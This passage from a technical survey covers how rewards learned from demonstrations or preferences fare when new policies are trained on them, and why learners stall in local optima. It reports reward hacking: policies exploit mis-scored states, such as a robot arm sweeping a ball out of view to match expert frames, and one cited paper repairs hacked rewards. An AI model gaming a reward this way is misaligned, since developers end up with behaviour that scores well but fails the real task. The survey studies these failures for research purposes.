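A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues, also with synthetic preferences, shows another way that training a new policy on a frozen reward can go wrong. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and the true reward favours staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons often included too little of the outside room to determine its rewards. The neural network still scored every square, and in some runs it scored a few outside squares higher than any inside.

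The first learner could do well despite these errors because it rarely went near the squares where they occurred. The researchers computed the best new policy for each frozen reward directly, with a small bonus for randomness, so a single square with too high a reward could draw the policy to it. Some new policies did much better than the first learners whose rewards they used, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns close to zero.

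Averaging five reward networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, removed the failures. All the newcomers then did at least as well as their first learners. Averaging shrinks an error that only one network makes. If one network gives an outside square 12 points by accident and the other four give it 0, the average is 2.4, which is less than the 10 points an inside square is worth. The ensemble hardly changed the first learners' performance, so a researcher who looked only at them would have seen no benefit.

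An ensemble reduces errors that its members don't share. It would help less with the hovering robot in the cup example, because the robot's high score came from the recordings themselves. Every network trained on those recordings could learn the same mistake, and averaging would preserve it.

### Retraining on rewards from demonstrations

Sapora and colleagues tested relearning with rewards learned from expert data. For each simulated robot, they used 100 recorded episodes from an expert policy trained by reinforcement learning for 50 million steps. They learned rewards with a version of GAIL that included several known improvements, such as a penalty that stabilises the discriminator. The discriminator scored only states, not actions. They then froze the final reward and trained new policies on it in the same environment.

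In Ant, a four-legged robot, the new policies ended with a negative return. In Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they improved at first but levelled off well below the expert. The environment had not changed, so poor transfer to a new environment can't explain these failures.

Some rewards learned from demonstrations can train a new policy. McKinney and colleagues note that f-IRL, an earlier method by Ni and colleagues, produced new policies that matched the expert in Ni and colleagues' own relearning tests. f-IRL adjusts an explicit reward function so that the learner visits states as often as the expert does, instead of using a discriminator's output as the reward. How a reward is learned therefore seems to matter as much as the kind of data used.

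### Bringing weak behaviour back

Sapora and colleagues' remedy, IRL++, keeps the alternating steps, which take little compute, but trains the discriminator against a wider range of learners. It has three main parts.

- A policy buffer stores episodes from every policy so far, and the discriminator trains on all of them, not just the latest. In the walking example, it would keep seeing the robot on the floor, so the score for lying would stay low.
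- An ensemble averages the rewards of five discriminators, each of which trains on episodes from a different learner. Five learners wander into different states, so together they cover more ground.
- Random resets occasionally replace a learner with an untrained one. They are common at the start of the run and become steadily rarer.

The resets bring back part of the classical approach. After each one, an untrained policy learns from the current reward, and if the reward misleads it, the discriminator gets new examples of what went wrong. The buffer can't provide these examples alone because it only holds behaviour that earlier rewards produced, and a later reward may lead an untrained policy to behave in ways that no earlier policy did.

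Given enough training, new policies did much better with IRL++ rewards than with the standard rewards. Training was still slow in Walker and Ant, and the full method, EvIL, adds an evolved shaping term to speed it up. New policies trained on the IRL++ rewards also outperformed clones in environments that differed from the original, both when a random action replaced the chosen one 5 percent of the time and when the lengths of the robot's limbs changed.

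To see which parts mattered, Sapora and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards at the end of reward learning, on the states the learner visited. They did this with one learner and with five.

| Version | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Standard with a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Standard with the policy buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
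| Standard with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All repairs | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All repairs except the buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| All repairs except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Resets made the biggest difference. With five learners, adding resets to the standard method raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.63, almost as high as with all the repairs, and removing them from the full set of repairs lowered it to 0.25. A larger reward network made results worse, so the standard method's failure was not due to a network too small to represent a good reward. The one-learner figures are noisy, with standard errors often around 0.1, so their smaller differences mean little.

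These are correlations between rewards, though, not the returns of new policies. A potential-based shaping term can lower the correlation without changing which policy is best, and a high correlation on the states one learner visited doesn't show how the reward behaves on other states. The ablation supports the idea that fresh, unskilled learners improve the reward, but it doesn't measure how much each fix improves a new policy's behaviour.

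### Keeping the reward and the policy in step

Other researchers have tried to control how the reward changes from one round to the next. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, introduce a method called PIRO that penalises large changes. For a reward with parameters $\theta$, let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that the best policy for that reward gives to the expert's actions. Computing $\ell$ for a new reward would require training a new policy, so Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound that uses only the old one:

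$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}) \;\geq\; J(\pi_E, r_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}, r_{\text{new}}) - C \max_{s,a} \big| r_{\text{new}}(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a) \big|$$

Here $J$ includes a bonus for randomness, except that it omits the expert's own bonus, which is constant, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the task. The first two terms grow as the gap between the expert and the old policy widens, and the last term penalises any change to the reward, wherever it happens. If each update maximises this bound and each policy is exactly optimal for its reward, $\ell$ never falls.

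This guarantee is relevant to new policies because it concerns the best policy for each reward, not one learner's progress. A policy that fully optimizes the final reward should fit the expert's actions at least as well as the best policies for earlier rewards did. The practical algorithm departs from the theory in two ways that matter for reuse. It improves the existing policy for a few rounds instead of solving each reward exactly, and it measures the change in reward only on expert data and the current policy's episodes, not over all states and actions. The reward for lying on the floor could therefore still drift once the learner stays upright.

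PIRO produces strong policies from a single expert episode. In Ant, it reached an average return of 5,967, compared with 5,926 for the expert and 997 for GAIL. In Humanoid, it reached 5,955, compared with 5,501 for the expert and 508 for GAIL. Chen and colleagues present these figures as evidence of both imitation and reward recovery, but they support only the claim about imitation, because they come from policies trained alongside the reward. There is better evidence about the reward from a 7-by-7 grid, where the learned reward closely matched the true one. In LunarLander, a simulated landing craft, a reward learned in calm conditions also led to mostly successful landings in wind. However, the results show only individual landings, some of them failures, with no average score to compare with the original policy's.

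Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested reuse more directly. Like Ho and Ermon, they call a discriminator's reward local, and they want a global one that a new learner can optimise from a random start. Their method, TRIRL, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and train a classifier to estimate $D(s,a)$, the logarithm of how much more often the expert visits a state and action than the learner does.
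2. Move the reward part of the way towards that estimate, $\tilde{r} = (1-\epsilon)\,r + \epsilon\beta D$, where $\beta$ sets the scale.
3. Improve the policy on $\tilde{r}$, but only within a limited distance of the old policy.
4. Go back and shorten the reward step from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/(1+\eta)$, where $\eta$ measures how strongly the limit held the policy back.

The last step shortens the change in the reward to match the policy, which has improved only locally and so isn't the best policy for $\tilde{r}$. Diwan and colleagues prove that if the old policy was the best for the old reward, the new policy is the best for the reward with the shorter step, when a bonus for randomness is included. If $\epsilon$ is 0.4 and $\eta$ is 3, the reward moves by 0.1 instead of 0.4. Each round then ends with a matching reward and policy, as in the classical loop, but without a full round of reinforcement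 learning.

The running average also retains part of each earlier reward estimate. With a step of 0.1 in every round, an estimate from ten rounds ago still has 35 percent of its original weight, so the comparison between early, clumsy behaviour and the expert fades gradually instead of disappearing at the next update. After 50 rounds, less than 1 percent of the weight would remain.

To test reuse, Diwan and colleagues froze each learned reward and trained policies from new random starts. They compared TRIRL with AIRL, the method by Fu and colleagues that tries to separate the reward from its shaping term. On a scale where the expert scores about 1, the average results were:

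| Task | TRIRL, first learner | TRIRL, newcomer | AIRL, first learner | AIRL, newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

On the three simulated robots, new policies trained on TRIRL's frozen rewards scored 69 to 84 percent as high as the first policies, while those trained on AIRL's scored about 20 percent as high. On Hopper, AIRL's first policy scored higher than TRIRL's (0.68 to 0.49), but its new policy scored lower (0.12 to 0.36). Choosing between the two rewards by the first policy's score would therefore have selected the one that was worse for training a new policy.

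New policies trained on TRIRL's rewards still lose some performance, nearly a third in Ant. The proof assumes exact estimates and exact policy improvement, which neural networks don't provide. This test also used a version of TRIRL whose reward is a weighted sum of features, which may have made the reward easier to reuse. Results varied widely in changed environments. New policies trained on TRIRL's HalfCheetah reward reached 0.63 in a headwind but only 0.30 under Martian gravity.

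Fitting the reward without a learner also keeps it from depending on one learner's history. In the same comparison, a method called NEAR had identical scores for first learners and newcomers because its reward doesn't change as the policy trains, but those scores were low, from 0.09 in HalfCheetah to 0.46 in Ant. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) also avoids the alternation. It fits a diffusion policy, a type of generative model, to the demonstrations, derives the reward's training signal from that policy, and trains each component only once. Such methods remove the gap between the two learners by design, but they also give up the learner's failed attempts, which IRL++ deliberately collects.

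### Repairing a reward and training on it for longer

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports a relearning test on rewards that began as flawed, hand-written formulas. The method learns a correction to the formula from simulated preferences, so the evidence is again indirect for expert data. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and a simulated judge compares its episodes with those of a reference policy. In three of the four tasks, the reference policy was cloned from human decisions or demonstrations.

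When the original formula ranks a pair of episodes wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse episode instead of raising the score of the better one. This targets spurious high rewards that a learner has found. The method also keeps comparisons from all earlier rounds, much as the policy buffer in IRL++ keeps old episodes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and trained three new policies for each task, each from a different random start. The new policies came close to the best achievable performance in controlling traffic, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. Training them for longer than the policies used in reward learning did not hurt performance in the traffic task and improved it in the pandemic task. In the insulin task, much longer training eventually made the true performance worse. Hatgis-Kessell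 and colleagues therefore advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the policies trained during the repair.

That advice is sensible, but it also shows the limits of the repaired reward. New policies trained successfully on this reward from several random starts, yet it still became unreliable when a policy optimised it for longer. A relearning test that stops early can miss this failure.

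### Beating the expert's score and never reaching it

A new policy with a poor true return may have optimised the learned reward too well or not well enough. Comparing its return under the learned reward with the expert's can distinguish the two cases. If $J(\pi, f) > J(\pi_E, f)$, the learned reward wrongly scores the new policy's behaviour above the expert's. If $J(\pi, f) < J(\pi_E, f)$, the expert still scores higher under the learned reward, and training has failed to match that score. This comparison doesn't require the true reward, since the expert's recorded episodes give an estimate of $J(\pi_E, f)$.

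The hovering robot beats the expert's score, earning 9 points where a full cup on the table earns 8. Longer training would only make it hover more reliably. In the walking example, the newcomer on the floor earns 0.7 points per step and the expert earns 2.3, so the frozen reward ranks the two correctly, but the newcomer still doesn't get up. Longer training could help if the newcomer happened to try walking, but the remedy is more likely to be a better score for standing or a different starting point.

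The failures in the two-room grid resemble that of the hovering robot. McKinney and colleagues computed the best policy for each frozen reward, so poor search can't explain the near-zero returns. The decline in the insulin task is probably the same kind of failure. Getting stuck wouldn't obviously make a policy worse, but continuing to raise its learned return could lower its true return. This is an inference, because the published curves show only the true return.

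The plateaus in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid are harder to classify. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the new policies may be stuck and might never reach the expert's performance however long they train, which would put them in the same category as the robot on the floor. But the learned return could still be rising while the true return is flat. The new policies trained on IRL++ rewards in Walker and Ant are more informative, because they improved slowly and ended far ahead of those trained on the standard rewards. In those cases, the frozen reward did favour better behaviour, and the main difficulty was how long training took.

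## Local optima between novice and expert behaviour

In the walking example, the novice stays on the floor because standing up scores less than lying down, even though walking scores more than either. Such a reward is non-monotone, meaning that it is higher for an expert than for a novice but drops somewhere between the two. Scoring clones seldom reveals this drop because most of them behave too much like the expert. The problem can occur in a task with only two steps, for which training can be worked out exactly.

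### A task with two steps

Suppose a robot must enter a room and fetch a box. It enters with probability $p$ and, once inside, fetches the box with probability $q$.

| Outcome | Probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | $1-p$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Enters and fails | $p(1-q)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Enters and finishes | $pq$ | 1 | 1 |

The 0.5 could easily come from expert data. Every recording starts with the robot outside the room, so standing there partly resembles expert behaviour. No recording shows the robot fumbling inside.

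This looks like a mild error. The learned reward never puts two episodes in the wrong order, since the true reward ties staying out with failing and the learned reward only breaks the tie. The two rewards also agree on the best policy, which is to enter and finish every time. The true return is $pq$, and the learned return is

$$J(p,q) = 0.5(1-p) + pq$$

Now take six policies for which $p$ and $q$ have the same value, $x$.

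| $x$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 0 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Learned return | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1 |

The ranking is perfect, even though the set includes a policy that never enters the room. A policy with $x = 0.25$ would expose the error, because it succeeds in about 6 percent of episodes but has a learned return of 0.4375, less than the 0.50 for never entering. Adding it would put only 1 of the 21 pairs among the seven policies in the wrong order.

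A learner that improves by small steps follows the gradient of the learned return:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = q - 0.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = p$$

Entering pays off only if the robot finishes more than half the time once inside. Practice inside the room always helps, but the robot gets less of it the less often it enters. A learner that starts at $p = q = 0.2$ is therefore in a race. It has to raise $q$ to 0.5 before $p$ falls to 0, and it loses:

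| $p$ | $q$ | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.440 | 0.040 |
| 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.460 | 0.035 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.476 | 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.489 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.500 | 0 |

The learned return rises throughout training while the true return falls to zero. When the steps are very small, $p^2 - (q-0.5)^2$ doesn't change during training, because the two gradients cancel in its derivative. It starts at $0.04 - 0.09 = -0.05$, so when training ends at $p = 0$, $q$ must be $0.5 - \sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.28.

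Adding the two gradients shows that the sum $p + q$ changes at a rate of $p + q - 0.5$. A sum that starts above 0.5 therefore keeps growing until the robot reaches full success, while one that starts below 0.5 keeps shrinking and the robot ends up never entering the room. The five clones that do enter the room have sums of 1.2 or more, well above 0.5.

The true reward's gradient is $q$ with respect to $p$ and $p$ with respect to $q$. Both are positive at the same starting point, $p = q = 0.2$, so a learner trained on the true reward increases $p$ and $q$ until it succeeds every time. Since the task can be learned from that start, the 0.5 for staying out must cause the failure.

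If staying out scores $c$ instead of 0.5, training succeeds when $p + q$ starts above $c$. Starting from $p = q = 0.2$, it succeeds for any $c$ below 0.4 and fails for any $c$ above 0.4. But the six policies are ranked perfectly for every $c$ from 0 up to 0.6, so within that range the ranking test gives the same result whether or not the reward can train this learner.

### Dips, local optima and failures to explore

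If $p$ and $q$ rise together from 0 to 1, the learned return dips from 0.50 to 0.4375 before it recovers. A dip along one path doesn't always trap a learner, because another path may avoid it.

If a robot starting at $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.2$ first learned to enter every time and only then practised fetching, its learned return would fall from 0.38 to 0.20 before rising to 1. Under gradient ascent, the robot instead enters less often at first, with $p$ falling to about 0.26 while $q$ climbs to 0.5. Both then rise to 1. The dip does no harm because the learner never follows the first route.

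A local optimum is a stricter condition, since no small change in any direction can raise the return. The policy with $p = 0$ and $q = 0.28$ meets it because entering slightly more often lowers the learned return, and changing $q$ has no effect on a robot that never enters. The same is true of every policy with $p = 0$ and $q$ below 0.5. This task has only two directions to check, but a neural network has far more. A dip across a series of intermediate policies therefore suggests that a learner may get stuck, but doesn't prove that it will.

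Failure to explore is a different problem, in which the reward would lead the learner the right way but the learner tries the better behaviour too rarely to find out. Under the true reward, a robot at $p = q = 0.001$ has positive gradients for both, but it succeeds once in a million episodes. If it estimates its gradients from 10,000 episodes, it will almost certainly see no success. More episodes or bolder exploration would help. Neither would help the robot at $p = q = 0.2$ under the learned reward. That robot already succeeds in one episode out of 25 and gets the full point each time, so more episodes would only give it a more precise estimate of a gradient that leads out of the room.

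*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) describes a failure to explore. A simulated robot arm had to lift a block to a point in the air, with a penalty at every step until the block got there. A standard method without demonstrations always failed, because random movements almost never grasp a block. The reward was adequate, since earlier work had made lifting the easiest of three tasks by starting half the episodes with the block already in the gripper.

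Changing where episodes start can also remove some local optima. Suppose 10 percent of episodes start with the robot already inside the room. The robot then practises fetching even when $p$ is 0, so $q$ keeps rising, and entering becomes worthwhile once $q$ passes 0.5. More generally, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient ascent on the action probabilities themselves comes close to the best policy if the starting states cover the states that the best policy visits. It also proves that methods of this kind can't avoid depending on such coverage, even with exact gradients. The two-step task lacks this coverage because every episode starts outside.

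### When the trap only slows the learner

So far the learner has changed $p$ and $q$ directly. In practice, most policies instead compute a number for each action, called a logit, and convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives an action a probability of exactly 0. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that the return of such a policy usually has no stationary points, and that the policy reaches the optimum only in the limit, as some logits go to infinity.

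This turns the permanent trap in the two-step task into a delay. With one logit for $p$ and one for $q$, exact gradient ascent from $p = q = 0.2$ lowers $p$ to about 0.09 by the time $q$ reaches 0.5, and then both recover. The delay gets much worse with lower starting values. From $p = q = 0.1$, the robot's entry rate falls to about once in 280 episodes before it recovers, and from $p = q = 0.05$, to about once in 90,000. A learner that estimates its gradients from real episodes would hardly ever go inside at that point, so it would be effectively stuck.

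Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show the same kind of delay in a task with a single decision between three actions, worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Each logit $\theta(a)$ changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage:

$$\frac{d\theta(a)}{dt} = \pi(a)\,A^{\pi}(a)$$

A good action that the policy rarely takes therefore gains slowly. Mei and colleagues compared two starting policies that differ by only 4 percentage points:

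| Start | Best action | Second-best action | Worst action | Logit growth, best | Logit growth, second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 1% | 94% | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Bad | 1% | 5% | 94% | 0.009 | 0.038 |

Mei and Osband (2026) report in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that a policy with a good starting point quickly learned the best action. From a bad starting point, it first moved towards the second-best action, then took more than 7,000 updates to escape, even with exact gradients. They call this self-trapping. The worst action lowers the average reward, which keeps the second-best action's advantage positive, so its logit keeps growing. The best action has a larger advantage, but its logit grows slowly because the policy rarely chooses it.

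Mei and colleagues proved that the policy always converges to the optimal one, but training can still take impractically long. For a single decision, the policy's shortfall after $t$ updates is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability it gives the best action during training. If $c$ is 0.01, the bound is $10{,}000/t$, and if $c$ is 0.001, it is $1{,}000{,}000/t$.

Mei and Osband's remedy is to weight each action's contribution to the update by a function of its advantage times its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, so that actions that are both rare and harmful count for very little. In the three-action task, this method escaped far faster than the standard update. Mei and Osband show with a counterexample that it can still get stuck when one set of parameters serves several states. When they trained a small neural network on images of digits, though, it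 recovered from bad starts faster than the standard update. A better update can't fully make up for a wrong reward. As long as $q$ is below 0.5 in the two-step task, staying out has the higher learned return, so any method that follows advantages will make the robot enter less often.

### How long a mediocre answer can hold up training

These examples show that a learner can take a long time to leave a mediocre action. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines how a learner gets so close to such an action and how long the delay can last. It studies language models and doesn't use rewards learned from expert demonstrations, but its theory applies to any reward for a single decision.

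In their main theorem, a policy chooses among a finite number of answers to one prompt. One answer is the best. Another is mediocre, with a reward above the policy's starting average but below the best answer's. All the others have rewards below the starting average. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the answers share no features, so training on one answer does not directly change another's logit.

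Shang and colleagues compare two training runs from the same start. The first uses the true reward. The second uses a reward that is identical except that it gives the mediocre answer the lowest score. Let $t_\star$ and $t_\star^{\text{no-med}}$ be the times that the two runs take to come within a small distance of the best possible true reward. The theorem states that for any length of time $T$, however long,

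$$t_\star - t_\star^{\text{no-med}} \geq T$$

if the best answer's starting probability is low enough. The proof has three main steps:

1. The mediocre answer has a smaller advantage than the best one but is much more likely, so its logit grows faster. The best answer's probability falls as a result.
2. This continues until nearly all the probability is on the mediocre answer. The average reward is then almost equal to the mediocre answer's reward, and the gradient almost vanishes. If $\pi_0$ is the best answer's starting probability, escaping takes a time of at least the order of $\pi_0^{-14/13}$.
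3. In the second run, the mediocre answer has a negative advantage throughout. Probability moves straight to the best answer, in a time of at most the order of $\pi_0^{-1}$.

The theorem allows an arbitrarily long delay, but both runs take longer as the best answer becomes rarer, and the ratio of the two bounds grows only as $\pi_0^{-1/13}$. If the best answer becomes a million times rarer, the ratio grows about threefold. The true ratio may be larger, since these are only bounds.

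The full version of the theorem also holds only under narrow conditions. If the rewards are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the bad ones, the bad answers must start with a combined probability of 4 to 8 percent, and the best answer with less than about one in a million. The mediocre answer must therefore start with more than 90 percent.

A simulation suggests that the effect doesn't depend on such extreme conditions. Shang and colleagues used five answers, with a reward of 1 for the best, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the other three. The mediocre answer started with a probability of 50 percent and the best with 5, 10 or 15 percent. At the 5 percent start, the average reward is exactly 0, so the advantages equal the rewards:

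| Answer | Starting probability | Advantage | Logit growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −1 | −0.15 |

The mediocre answer's logit grows eight times as fast as the best one's. In the simulation, the policy put most of its probability on the mediocre answer and stalled there. When the mediocre answer scored −1 instead, the policy went directly to the best answer. The difference between the two runs was larger when the best answer had a lower starting probability. The pattern was similar when the learner estimated its gradients from samples.

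The stalled policy was trained on the true reward, so the stall wasn't caused by an error in the reward. The true reward also wasn't too flat to learn from at the start. Its scores were initially more spread out than those of the altered reward, and became nearly uniform only once the policy had settled on the mediocre answer. If a new policy stalls on a learned reward, the stall alone therefore doesn't prove that the reward is wrong. When the true reward is known, training on it from the same start can distinguish a wrong reward from a local optimum.

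Similarity between the mediocre and best answers can make a stall better or worse. Shang and colleagues found that if the two answers' features point in opposing directions, learning the mediocre answer makes the best one less likely, and the policy may never reach it. If the features are similar, progress on the mediocre answer can carry over to the best one. When they are extremely similar, the policy may even need the reward for the mediocre answer to reach the best one. This is presumably why partial progress sometimes helps. For example, learning to lift a box teaches a robot something about carrying it, but learning to wait outside the room doesn't help it learn to fetch the box.

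### Which reward errors do harm

Shang and colleagues use this theory to sort reward errors by their effect on training:

| Error in the learned reward | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy learns the bad answer |
| A bad answer that is likelier than the best one scores between the starting average and the best | Harmful: the policy may stall near the bad answer |
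| A wrong score is below the policy's starting average | Benign, unless the answer is actually the best |
| An answer with a wrong score is very unlikely at the start | Benign |
| A mediocre answer that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial: the policy avoids a stall |

The hovering robot in the cup example is a case of the first error, and the robot outside the room fits the second. Staying out earns a true reward of 0, and the robot initially does it 80 percent of the time. The learned score for staying out is 0.5, which is above the initial average score of 0.44 but below the score of 1 for finishing. The theorem doesn't cover two-step tasks, but the cause is much the same.

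The categories depend on the starting policy as well as the reward. A wrong score for lying on the floor has little effect on a policy that already walks, since it rarely lies down, but it greatly affects a novice policy.

Errors on unlikely answers can also be called benign only for a limited length of training. Shang and colleagues prove that a reward with errors only on these answers produces nearly the same policy as the true reward over a given length of training, if the answers' initial probability is low enough. The maximum allowed probability shrinks exponentially as that length grows. An error that is harmless early in training may therefore become harmful if the policy later drifts towards the affected answers.

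A measure that only counts wrongly ordered pairs gives all these errors equal weight, so Shang and colleagues proposed a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy.

### Partial credit

The partial credit that designers often add to help a learner get started can create the same kind of stall. Shang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They added two instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts, using the same two throughout a training run. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Another required exactly 13 numbers and every word on a new line.

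The experiment compared a partial-credit reward, which gave 0.5 for each of two instructions the model followed, with a binary reward, which gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt (96 here) and compares their rewards.

When the model was much more likely to follow one instruction than the other at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. Suppose that 60 of the 96 answers follow only the easy instruction, one follows both and the other 35 follow neither. If following one instruction earns half credit, the average reward is about 0.32. Each of the 60 half-right answers then has an advantage of about 0.18, for a total of 10.6, while the one fully correct answer has an advantage of 0.68. Training therefore reinforces the half-right answers, taken together, about 16 times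 as strongly as the fully correct one.

The binary reward avoids the stall that partial credit can cause, and in the experiment it taught the model to follow both instructions in about half of the runs. In the other runs, the model learned neither. Success depended on the model producing enough fully correct answers by chance during exploration. If none of the 96 answers follows both instructions, they all receive a reward of 0 and the model has nothing to learn from.

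Neither reward is better in general. Both tended to work well when the model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start. In some other cases, one instruction was much harder at the start, and the model still learned both quickly with partial credit but sometimes failed with the binary reward. Shang and colleagues also point to earlier work in which models that almost never succeeded at first did better with partial credit early in training and a binary reward later. This order makes sense because partial credit is most useful before the learner has seen any full successes and most harmful once it can settle for partial success.

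### Two older cases from robotics

Nair and colleagues saw training stall in a similar way in 2017, when they taught a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. They wrote their reward by hand instead of learning it from data. It gave a point for every block in its correct place, so it ranked towers correctly. The learner also had 100 human demonstrations, which it replayed alongside its own experience, and an extra training term that pulled its actions towards the demonstrator's.

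Without that extra term, an agent meant to stack four blocks learned to place one block on the first and then pause. Nair and colleagues explain that continuing was risky because the arm could knock over a block already in place. Suppose an attempt at the third block succeeds 20 percent of the time and knocks off the second block 40 percent of the time. The attempt then lowers the expected reward by 0.2 points for every remaining step, so the agent does better by keeping still. Practice would improve the odds, but the agent gets none while it keeps still. This closely resembles the case of the robot outside the room, even though the reward for the blocks contains no obvious error.

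The agent built the tower of four in 91 percent of trials with the extra term and never without it. Nair and colleagues also tried starting some episodes from positions in the demonstrations, where part of the tower already stood. This raised the success rate for six blocks from 4 to 32 percent but lowered it for four blocks from 91 to 73 percent. The six-block results come from one training run per method and the four-block results from two, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results are also not conclusive evidence that risk caused the pause, because both changes would help an agent that had never discovered how to place the next block.

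The second case involves a reward based on expert recordings. In *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a basketball and drop it in a basket. The learner had ten expert videos, with no record of the expert's actions. Its reward came from trajectory matching, which paired the frames of the learner's episode with the frames of an expert video so that the total difference between paired frames was as small as possible. Each of the learner's frames scored higher the more closely it resembled the expert frames it was paired with.

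The arm learned to sweep the ball out of the camera's view and move its empty gripper to the basket. After the sweep, most of its movement looked like the expert's, apart from the missing ball. The arm sometimes lifted the ball during training, so failure to explore can't be the whole explanation. But it usually then dropped the ball or failed to carry it to the basket. Those episodes scored higher than sweeping in the early steps and much lower in the later ones, so the learner estimated that lifting was worth less than sweeping. When Liu and colleagues trimmed the expert videos to the part where the arm reaches for the ball and grasps it, the learner quickly learned to grasp.

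Lifting the ball has the same role as entering the room. It increases the reward only if the rest of the task goes well, and the learner gives it up before getting good at the rest. Unlike a discriminator, the scoring rule stayed the same throughout training, so a changing reward can't have caused the failure.

Liu and colleagues' solution was automatic discount scheduling, which leaves the reward alone and changes how far ahead the learner looks. At first, a low discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for almost nothing. A progress check then works out how many steps of the demonstration the learner can follow:

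1. For each frame of the learner's episode, find the most similar frame in an expert video.
2. Count how many of these matches can be kept so that they run forward in time, skipping any that are out of order.
3. If the count over the first $k+1$ steps is at least 90 percent of the lowest count between any two expert videos, raise $k$ by one.
4. Set $\gamma = 0.2^{1/k}$, so that rewards after step $k$ have at most 20 percent of their full weight.

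When $k$ is 10, $\gamma$ is about 0.85, and a reward at step 50 has less than a thousandth of its full weight. Rewards near the basket then hardly affect whether the learner picks up the ball. When $k$ reaches 50, $\gamma$ is about 0.97, and later rewards start to matter.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine manipulation tasks, with eight training runs for each. It had the highest final success rate on seven tasks and learned faster on eight. The gains were larger on harder tasks such as basketball, where the later steps depend heavily on the earlier ones. The method also beat four fixed discount factors, from 0.9 to 0.99, and generally beat two schedules that raised the factor at a preset pace. Both starting with a low factor and tying it to the learner's progress therefore seem to matter. The best setting varied by task. Giving later rewards less weight helped with basketball,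 where the hard part comes early, while giving them more weight helped with an assembly task, where the hard part is fitting a ring onto a peg at the end.

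## Rewards that rank correctly but teach slowly

A learned reward can rise all the way from novice to expert, with no dip to trap a learner, and still teach a novice very slowly. This happens when it barely separates the things that a novice does. Suppose a robot's episodes can end in five ways:

| Outcome | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 1 |

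The learned reward puts all ten pairs of outcomes in the right order. But for a novice that produces A, B and C equally often and almost never D or E, outcome C's advantage over the novice's average is 0.1 under the true reward and only 0.001 under the learned one. A test against clones would probably miss this because good and bad clones differ mainly in how often they reach D or E, and the learned reward separates those outcomes from C even more clearly than the true reward does.

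A discriminator can easily produce such scores. With GAIL's formula, these scores correspond to estimated probabilities of about 0, 0.1, 0.2, 59 and 63 percent that the behaviour is the expert's. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) explains that early in training, a discriminator quickly learns to tell the learner from the expert perfectly, and then gives everything the learner does a score of 0. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that gradients vanish in methods of this kind when the expert's behaviour and the learner's do not overlap.

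Part of the problem is the formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 percent differ twofold, but GAIL's formula turns them into rewards only 0.001 apart. Using $\log D$ instead would put them 0.69 apart, but $\log D$ is never positive, which can encourage an agent to end its episodes early. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for formulas that train better policies.

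### Reward variance and training time

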